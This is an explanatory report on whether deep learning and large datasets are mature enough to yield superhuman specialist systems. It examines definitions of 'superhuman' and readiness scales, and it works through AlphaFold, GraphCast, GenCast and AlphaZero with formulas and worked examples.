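# Whether deep learning and large-scale data processing are mature enough to support superhuman specialist systems across many fields

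## What a superhuman specialist is and what maturity means

A superhuman specialist is a computer system that outperforms the best human practitioners at the tasks of one field, such as chess, radiology or contract law, regardless of how well it performs in other fields. Most recent candidates use deep learning, a family of methods in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data instead of writing rules for the task. Some researchers and investors think the main scientific discovery behind such systems has already been made, and that building them in field after field now mostly requires gathering data and applying known engineering. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "superhuman" and "mature" mean, and people use both words loosely.

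Chess is a clear example of a field with superhuman specialists. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess engines have become far stronger since. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay sceptical about fast progress in general, includes an offer to bet life savings that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, would win 100 games before its human opponents won one. Hardly anyone disputes that engines play better than people, because both sides play the same game and the rules settle who won. The engine is stronger whether it plays a club player, the world champion or a committee of grandmasters, unless the humans consult an engine too.

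Medical diagnosis is a disputed case. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a trial in which 149 actors played patients and texted with either a Google medical language model or one of 20 primary care doctors. Doctors who graded the conversations rated the model better on 28 of 32 characteristics and equal on the other four. That is a strong result against primary care doctors who have to type, but it doesn't show how the model would compare with the best diagnosticians, or with a doctor who can examine the patient, order tests and call a specialist.

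Mollick calls a system superhuman if it is better than most people, or even most experts, and the medical model meets that standard. In chess, superhuman means better than the best players, and the medical model has not been tested against the best doctors. People use the word in at least three ways: better than the average practitioner, better than the best individual, and better than the best team working with its usual tools. A patient choosing between a model and whichever doctor is on duty cares about the average. A superhuman specialist has to beat the best individuals, which is much harder to show because somebody has to find those people and get them to take the test.

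The human baseline is the group of people a system is compared with and the conditions they worked under, and changing it can change the result substantially. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later analysis that Mollick cites put it in the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The last figure is the relevant one for a comparison with lawyers, and it places GPT-4 slightly below the median.

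Outside contests with a winner and a loser, even the formal definitions of "superhuman" rely on human judges. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman general system by three conditions: it outperforms the human player in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average. The third condition is included because the meaning of "superhuman" is often unclear in games where one side's gain is not the other's loss. Medicine, law and teaching are more like those games than like chess.

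### Levels of performance

The most widely used scale comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale rates systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from level 0 to level 5. From level 2 upwards, each level is defined by a percentile of adults who already have the skill, so a test of English writing compares a system only with people fluent in English. Generality is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

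| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems placed here | General systems placed here in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculators, compilers | crowd work such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | none |
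| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and Stockfish is a chess engine. Morris and colleagues describe the placements as approximate. They put Deep Blue at level 4 although it beat the reigning champion, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later Google DeepMind document, lists it as an early example of superhuman performance. One match is weaker evidence than two decades of unbroken dominance, so a case can be made for either placement.

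On their scale, Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do under good conditions and leave actual deployment out of the definition. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, but add that it may only be Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They also leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools. For self-driving cars, they lean towards allowing tools because the realistic alternative to the machine is a driver with modern safety aids.

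In this report, a specialist is a system that excels in its field, whether or not it can do other things. Narrow AI is a stricter term, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines as a system that excels in its domain and lacks general intelligence or the ability to transfer its learning. AlphaZero is a specialist, and so would be a general language model that turned out to be better than every tax lawyer at tax law. Such a model would have to be better at the many tasks in its field, though. Mollick noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could give good diagnoses and still get the simple arithmetic of a prescription wrong.

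### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's output is the answer, such as the probability that the scan shows a tumour, a chess move or the next word of a sentence. In "deep learning", "deep" refers to the number of layers.

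At the start the parameters are random and so are the answers. Training changes the parameters to reduce an average error over examples. With N examples, each an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where θ stands for all the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's answer and ℓ measures how far that answer is from the correct one. The training program works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower L, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

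That formula shows much of the trouble with specialist systems. It is an average, so rare cases count for little. If one scan in 10,000 shows a certain disease, a network can miss every case and still be right on 99.99% of the scans. The average also covers only the examples that were collected, so if they all came from one hospital, it doesn't measure how the network does on another hospital's patients.

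Supervised learning trains a network on recorded examples with known answers, or labels. These may come from experts or from ordinary life, such as whether each visitor to an online shop buys something. Reinforcement learning does not need recorded answers. The network makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. The goal is to raise the average score rather than lower the average error. In a game, the rules determine the score, and AlphaZero learned through self-play, which means playing against itself. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that establishes whether an answer is right.

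Pre-training and post-training are stages of training, and the distinction between them is separate from the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast quantity of general text. This is a form of supervised learning, but nobody has to label the text because it already contains the next token. Post-training then makes this general predictor useful by training it on demonstrations of good answers, which is also supervised learning, on graded attempts, which is reinforcement learning, or on both.

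### The claim in its early forms

Researchers argued for using more data before they argued for deep learning. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, claimed that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They were writing about language software that mostly counted word sequences. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English from an earlier generation, held one million words. In 2006 Google released counts drawn from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, full of spelling mistakes and without expert annotation. The three researchers thought the millionfold difference in size outweighed those faults.

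They also reported what looked like a threshold in the amount of data needed. James Hays and Alexei Efros had built a program that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with material from other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to use, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

When people cite the title of the 2009 article, they tend to leave out part of its argument. Halevy and colleagues asked why speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded before easier tasks such as sorting documents by subject. Their answer was that people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, which produces huge numbers of matched inputs and outputs. Nobody parses sentences for a living on that scale, so a parser needs examples that skilled annotators produce slowly, at some expense, and with frequent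 disagreement. The thesis therefore predicts success where the world already produces a record of the task, and gives no particular reason for confidence elsewhere. Neural networks later displaced the memorised phrase tables that the article praised, but the condition about data does not depend on that technique.

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist turned venture capitalist, makes the stronger claim. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee (2018) wrote that AI had moved "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation". He meant that deep learning had been discovered and now had to be applied, much as earlier generations applied electricity to lighting, cooking and trains. Fortune (2018) explained the consequence in its review of the book: in an age of implementation, engineers need only be competent, and access to vast quantities of data matters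 most. On this view, self-driving cars, automated diagnosis and spoken translation are all applications of deep learning and need no new breakthrough.

Lee's evidence was a list of areas in which he said algorithms already beat humans: speech recognition, face recognition, chess, Go, reading MRI scans for certain cancers, and "any quantitative field", with lending and fraud detection as examples. He cited no trials and did not specify which humans the algorithms were compared with. The claims about chess and Go are true by any standard, but "any quantitative field" is an extrapolation. Lee also set conditions: huge data sets, great computing power and a single, clearly defined domain.

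Lee was far more pessimistic about general intelligence. He thought it would take dozens of big breakthroughs, when the field had seen one in 60 years, and that no known engineering path led there. That view has held up poorly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a clear trend towards flexible, generalist systems and describes OpenAI's o1 model as approaching the performance of human experts. Whether he was right about specialists is still an open question. A field that needs only implementation could have a superhuman system soon after it has the data, but if it needs one more discovery, and discoveries come at anything like the rate Lee gave, nobody can predict when that system will arrive.

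### Measuring maturity

A method is mature to the degree that engineers can apply it to a new field with predictable results and without a new research discovery. No standard scale measures exactly that. The closest is the scale of technology readiness levels that NASA introduced for space hardware, whose nine steps run from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in operation. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission, applies the scale to AI. Work at levels 1 to 4 takes place in the laboratory. Developers test the technology in conditions close to real ones at levels 5 and 6, and in real operation at levels 7 to 9.

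Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that a readiness level means little unless one specifies how general the technology has to be. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves about the floor is at level 9, and many homes have one. A robot that picks up objects, cleans under them and puts them back, with children and pets around, is at a much lower level. They therefore plotted readiness against generality for each technology. A steep fall in readiness as the task broadens suggests that fundamental research is missing. A flat curve at a middling level suggests that the obstacles are problems such as safety and usability, which may not require rethinking the foundations.

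The original scale has a weakness when it comes to software that learns: a project can show excellent test results while resting on data that are biased or that nobody had the right to use. Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, drew on spacecraft engineering to propose a more disciplined version for machine learning. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged later work in that line with two other frameworks, the European one among them. Their scale starts from the most realistic environment in which a system has demonstrably worked, which gives a provisional level ℓ from 1 to 9. Six dimensions can then pull the level down:

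- the specification of the task and of what counts as success
- the existence of the data and access to them
- data quality, including bias
- the legality of using the data
- the capture of expert knowledge where the task needs it
- the algorithm, including its evaluation on real data

Each dimension yields a cap c of 9 (no known problem), 6 or 4, and the final level is the lowest number in the set:

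level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without certification and 9 otherwise. A diagnostic program that a hospital runs every day might have ℓ = 9. Without regulatory approval, its maturity drops to 7, and if the legality of its training records is unresolved, to 4, however accurate the program is. Vasquez and colleagues add a rule that a project built on a proven pre-trained model gets no credit for what that model has done in other people's products.

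Language models applied the scale to ten graduate theses. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes in images, fell from level 5 to 4 when the model responsible for data quality found an acknowledgment in the thesis that the real test images were unbalanced between classes. The average level was 4.5 with the new method and 6.2 with a single language model using the European scale. The experiment covered only ten theses from one institution and had no expert ratings, so it cannot establish which average is more accurate. It does show that a readiness level depends heavily on who applies which rule, so a bare claim that a technology is "at level 7" deserves caution.

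A readiness level also describes one system in one setting, whereas maturity concerns the next field, where no system exists yet. The rule that maturity is not inherited applies to deep learning as a whole, so its success at Go does not show that it is mature enough for oncology. Each field has to be assessed separately on four questions, and under the minimum rule a bad answer to any one of them is enough to keep the field from counting as mature.

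A specialist system needs a training method that fits its field. Supervised learning needs recorded answers and reinforcement learning needs a score, and a field whose experts cannot agree on what a good answer looks like has trouble supplying either. The system also needs data. Four of the six dimensions in *RAIL* concern data, since records can be missing, poor or legally unavailable, and some of what experts know was never written down. Finally, the skill has to carry over to new cases, because training reduces error on the collected examples, while a specialist is useful for the cases outside them.

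Only the top three levels of the scale concern whether a system holds up in use, and they involve people as well as software. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, makes human readiness a separate checkpoint. This covers whether operators know the system's limits and failure modes, and whether the interface gives them what they need to decide when to rely on it. The paper compares this to aviation, where pilots have to qualify on a new system before flying with it.

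## Learning from measured records

The oldest way to build a specialist system is supervised learning from an archive of measurements. It also requires a network whose design suits the data and a test on cases left out of training. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are two of the clearest successes. In both fields the archive is decades older than the networks trained on it, and how it was created explains much of their success.

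### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Sequencing machines read the order of the amino acids quickly, but finding a single protein's shape by experiment takes months to years, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the AlphaFold 2 paper. Computing the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

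Simulating the physical forces between the atoms, the obvious approach, takes too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins. By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to rely on a statistical clue from evolution instead. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together from species to species, even if they sit far apart on the chain, because a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other. Comparing the same protein across many organisms therefore gives hints about which parts are in contact.

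AlphaFold 2 turns those hints into atomic positions:

1. A search program finds related sequences in large databases and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position on the chain. Biologists call this a multiple sequence alignment. If someone has already solved the structure of a similar protein, the program can add its coordinates as a template.
2. The network sets up another table with an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two relate in space. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, revises both tables repeatedly and passes information between them. Many of these revisions work on triangles of positions: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
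3. A structure module treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body. It starts with all of them at the same point, then shifts and rotates them into place. It does not enforce the bonds along the chain at this stage, so every part of the structure can settle at once.
4. The network takes its own output as a new input and goes through the whole process again several times. It then gives the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen, and a confidence score for each amino acid.

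The training error compares predicted atoms with measured ones. A program lines up the two structures on one amino acid, measures how far each atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every amino acid in the chain. With K alignments and N atoms, the error is roughly

E = (1/KN) Σₖ Σᵢ min(dₖᵢ, c)

where dₖᵢ is the distance for atom i under alignment k, and c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. Training took about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores. Jumper and colleagues got high accuracy from measured structures alone, and improved it by having a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences and then training a new network on a mixture of measurements and confident predictions.

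Much of the system's usefulness comes from its confidence score, because biologists need to know which regions of a predicted structure to trust. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data ended, the predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy.

### The test at CASP14

Protein structure prediction also has an unusually good test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. No team can train on those structures because they aren't public yet. The test is also harder than everyday use. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently solved structure picked at random is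 on average easier to predict than most CASP targets.

The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as an average over four distance limits:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of the protein's central carbon atoms (one per amino acid) that lie within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

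At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental structures. For the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models stayed below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The margin was so large that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow" before he knew whose entry it was.

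CASP separates automatic servers from groups of human experts, who can combine software with their own judgement. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares them on another similarity measure, the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, compared with 0.74 for the best human group and 0.70 for the best server. It therefore beat expert teams working with their usual tools, the most demanding of the human baselines, but only at prediction. Experiments supply the correct answers, so no program can do better than the experimenters on this test, though it can get close to their results in far less time.

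Other groups soon built similar systems. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes RoseTTAFold, which used ideas related to DeepMind's and approached AlphaFold's accuracy. In 2021 Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia, co-founded OpenFold to reproduce AlphaFold openly, and Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies now fund it to avoid depending on Google. When several groups can build a system of this kind, building one has become a matter of engineering to a considerable extent, at least for the problem it was designed to solve.

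### What the successors added

Proteins usually work by binding to other molecules, including other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts the joint structure of these complexes. AlphaFold 3 relies less on aligning related sequences than AlphaFold 2 and replaces its structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to the true atomic coordinates and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the network starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step.

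This design removed a good deal of machinery specific to proteins, but a generative network can produce a plausible compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the network on predictions from an older AlphaFold version, which show such stretches as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 clearly beat conventional docking programs, which fit a molecule into a protein's pocket, in a test on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. It did so even though the docking programs had information from the solved structures that AlphaFold 3 lacked. On ten RNA structures from the CASP15 prediction competition, it beat the best automatic system but fell short of the best entry with human expert help. Ten structures are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that human expertise could still improve predictions in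 a category with little data.

Progress on single proteins has since become slow, mainly because little was left to gain. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the field predicted every target's overall fold correctly at CASP16 in 2024, and that the improvement since 2022 was subtle. Predicting protein complexes is still an unsolved problem, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Most of the best groups at this task built on AlphaFold 3, generated many candidate structures and selected among them, and did better than AlphaFold 3's own server. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau and chose the categories for 2026 to cover areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded, including antibodies bound to their targets.

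Developers of several systems claimed advances in those areas in 2026. In February, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery sister company, announced a proprietary system that it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. In May, the research institute Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which draws on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub says ESMFold2 leads on standard benchmarks for antibodies and other protein pairs, and that proteins designed with it bound to five medically important targets in the laboratory. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than self-reported benchmark scores. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) quote outside scientists with reservations, including Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT, who pointed out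 that Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open competitors.

CASP17 provided a blind test in the same year. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel, then evaluates the candidate structures and picks the best. The information came from the supercomputer centre itself, and a first place doesn't show how closely the predicted structures matched experiment. The method is still informative, because combining existing engines and choosing well among their outputs is mostly engineering.

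The number of predicted protein structures has grown faster than their accuracy. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers over 260 million predictions, and The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that almost two million high-confidence complexes have been added. Biohub's atlas holds 1.1 billion predictions. Nobody has measured the true structure for most of these.

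### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

Conventional weather forecasting estimates the current state of the atmosphere and then uses supercomputers to solve the equations that govern how it changes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run the leading systems: HRES, which produces a single detailed forecast, and ENS, which produces 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of possible outcomes. Faster computers make such systems more accurate, but a bigger archive of past weather does not, as Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast*. Experts have to improve the equations and approximations by hand.

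GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learns from the archive directly. It divides the globe into a grid of about one million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. The network receives the current state Xᵗ and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the change over the next six hours:

Xᵗ⁺¹ = Xᵗ + g(Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹; θ)

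where g is the network with parameters θ. The predicted state then becomes an input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Errors can build up along the way, so Lam and colleagues trained the network first on single steps and then on runs of up to 12, which penalised mistakes that grow. With 36.7 million parameters, the network is tiny by the standards of language models. Its design reflects the shape of the problem: information travels over a mesh spread evenly around the sphere, with short links for local weather and long ones for distant influences.

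A single forecast trained on squared error has a built-in weakness. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the two, which is a weak smear over both paths. GraphCast's forecasts accordingly get blurrier as they reach further ahead. GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GenCast*, addresses this with diffusion. Each step starts from random noise and refines it into one sharp, possible next state. Repeating the process with different noise gives a different forecast, and together the forecasts represent a probability distribution:

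p(X¹, …, Xᵀ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = ∏ p(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹)

Scoring a set of forecasts takes more than measuring the distance to what happened. Price and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which one can write as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the actual value and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The expression is lowest, on average, when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty, so neither false confidence nor excessive caution pays off.

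| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one forecast | a set of 50 forecasts |
| Time step and length | 6 hours, 10 days | 12 hours, 15 days |
| Training years | 1979–2017 | 1979–2018 |
| Physics-based rival | HRES | ENS |
| Measure | root mean square error | CRPS |
| Targets with significantly better scores | 89.9% of 1,380 | 97.4% of 1,320 |
| Time for one forecast on one chip | under 1 minute | about 8 minutes |

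Each target is one variable at one height and one time ahead, so the percentages show how often one system beat the other, but not by how much. On a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's error was 7–14% lower than that of HRES, a solid improvement but much smaller than the gap at CASP14. Most of the targets on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in GraphCast's training. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues also blurred both systems' forecasts in the most favourable way, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of targets.

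Both headline figures exclude rain because the two teams did not trust the archive's rainfall data. The scores are therefore no evidence of how well the models predict rain, which is one of the things people most want from a forecast. The averages also don't show how well such models predict record-breaking weather.

Weather services have since moved on from both models to their own. A service can't start a forecast from an archive compiled after the event, so it has to use its own estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapted DeepMind's network to the Canadian service's estimates, and *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) used GenCast's real-time version as the baseline for a newer model. ECMWF put its own machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation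 in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces a set of forecasts. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a family of models developed from GraphCast. These services still run their physics-based models alongside the learned ones. On the readiness scale, this is the step from the laboratory to proven operation, and it took about three years from GraphCast's publication.

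### What the archives hold

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971. When Jumper and colleagues wrote, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Thousands of laboratories paid for their own work, so the archive has no single price. If each protein took six months, the work took 50,000 years of labour in total. Inc. Russia puts the current number of structures at over 200,000, which includes repeated measurements of the same protein.

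AlphaFold also needs the much larger databases of sequences without known structures. One database it searched held 2.2 billion sequences, many from soil and seawater. When Jumper and colleagues removed the two main collections of environmental sequences, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points, and a few proteins accounted for most of the drop. Accuracy is substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Even general AI agents that write their own code appear to depend on these databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports in its summary that such agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to the databases and much worse without it.

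A large archive can still contain too few examples of what a particular task requires. Inc. Russia reports an estimate that only about 10,000 public structures show a protein with a drug-like molecule attached. Five drug companies therefore trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their confidential structures without showing them to one another. On 1,056 test cases, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The work has not passed peer review, and outsiders can't freely test the model. If the result holds up, it supports the claim that the method is already good enough for some specialist tasks but needs more data.

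For weather, the archive is ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF. To produce it, ECMWF runs one version of its forecasting system over decades of past observations and corrects it towards what instruments recorded. This gives a complete and consistent picture of the atmosphere, even where there were no instruments. GraphCast used 39 years of ERA5 at four states a day, which is about 57,000 states of 236 million values each, or some 13 trillion numbers. The underlying observations came from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations that governments had funded to forecast the next day's weather.

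So the learned models still depend on physics. Physical equations helped fill in the archive they trained on, and weather services use a physics-based system to estimate the starting state for each forecast. In a field without a good simulator, a network like GraphCast would have had only scattered measurements to train on.

Both archives meet the condition that Halevy and colleagues set in 2009, because people had built them for their own reasons before anyone wanted them for machine learning. Each archive also stores its data in a standard form. Structural biologists deposit atomic coordinates in one public archive in a common format, and ERA5 has the same variables on the same grid for every hour. Without those conventions, engineers would have had to reconcile thousands of private formats before training.

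### Why these two fields

In both cases the task was fixed in advance, either to predict coordinates from a sequence or to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that this is also a limit, because a network trained on inputs and labels chosen in advance stays within the concepts behind them. In the mid-19th century, William Farr mapped London's cholera deaths and attributed them to bad air in low-lying districts, when the cause was contaminated water. A network trained on his records could have predicted deaths well without getting any closer to the cause. This is a serious objection to automating scientific discovery, but it matters less for a specialist system whose job is a defined prediction.

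The fields also agreed on how to measure error before deep learning arrived, so claims of success were easy to check. They had many records relative to the variety of cases. Old data remain useful because the laws behind them don't change. A protein measured in 1975 would fold the same way today, and air obeyed the same equations in 1979 as it does now. In lending or fraud detection, which Lee listed among the fields where algorithms already win, people change their behaviour in response to the system, so ten-year-old records may mislead.

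Good archives did not remove the need for research on the networks. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 was an entirely redesigned system with several new components. Later systems suggest greater maturity. AlphaFold 3 and GenCast both use diffusion, a general technique that already worked well on images, and Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 could do without some of the geometric machinery that AlphaFold 2 had needed. Engineers who meet the same conditions in a new field today would have many more existing components to reuse. Model size is still not decisive, however. R&D World's account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes a protein model with 111 million parameters that beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark.

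These evaluations usually compared a model with another method. The GraphCast and GenCast teams compared their models with physics-based simulations, but not with experienced forecasters who interpret those simulations for a particular region. Calling a model "better than the best human" at the underlying calculation means little, because no person could do it by hand.

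## Learning by trial against an exact score

AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast learned from archives that people had taken decades to fill. Reinforcement learning can do without an archive if a program can score every attempt correctly and with little computation. It can also pass human level in a way that imitation can't, because the network keeps whatever scores well, even if nobody has tried it, instead of learning to copy recorded human moves, including the mistakes.

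### How AlphaZero improves on itself

AlphaZero is the clearest example because it started with nothing except the rules of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

Here s is the position on the board and θ stands for the network's parameters. The list p gives each move a probability, and v estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs start out random, and AlphaZero improves them by repeating four steps:

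1. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network values that position, and the search adds the value to its records for every move along the line.
2. The search counts how often it tried each move from the current position. The shares, written π, are an improved version of p, and AlphaZero picks its move in proportion to them.
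3. The same network plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z. The next games use the updated network.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, even when the same network is used for both. Training the network on the better move gives the next search a better first guess. The actual results of games expose errors in the network's judgments, since a network that overrates its positions will lose games it predicted it would win.

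At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network gives to that move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed it, and the sum covers every move b available in s. k sets the weight of exploration. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, while the rest of the formula favours moves the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), k grows slowly with the number of visits. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), it stays close to 1.25 while the search is small.

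Suppose the search has run 16 simulations from a position with three legal moves, and k is 1.25. The square root of 16 is 4, so the exploration term for move A is 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 / 11, or 0.27.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The search follows B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose the simulation reaches a new position worth 0.5 to the player who chose B. The average for B rises to (5 × 0.20 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.25, and B again scores higher than A in the next comparison, 0.47 to 0.38. If the new position had been worth −0.7, the average for B would have dropped to 0.05 and the next simulation would have followed A.

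After 800 simulations the counts might be 240 for A, 520 for B and 40 for C. Dividing by 800 gives π = (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), compared with the network's original (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the result and the estimate. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The sum over moves measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search's. In this example it contributes 1.05, and it would fall to 0.79 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalises large parameters to discourage the network from memorising individual games, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

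In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, generated by 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network made up for the smaller search by selecting which moves to examine. No human played in the match, but conventional engines had already been stronger than people for years. The two programs ran on different hardware, which makes the exact margin hard to interpret.

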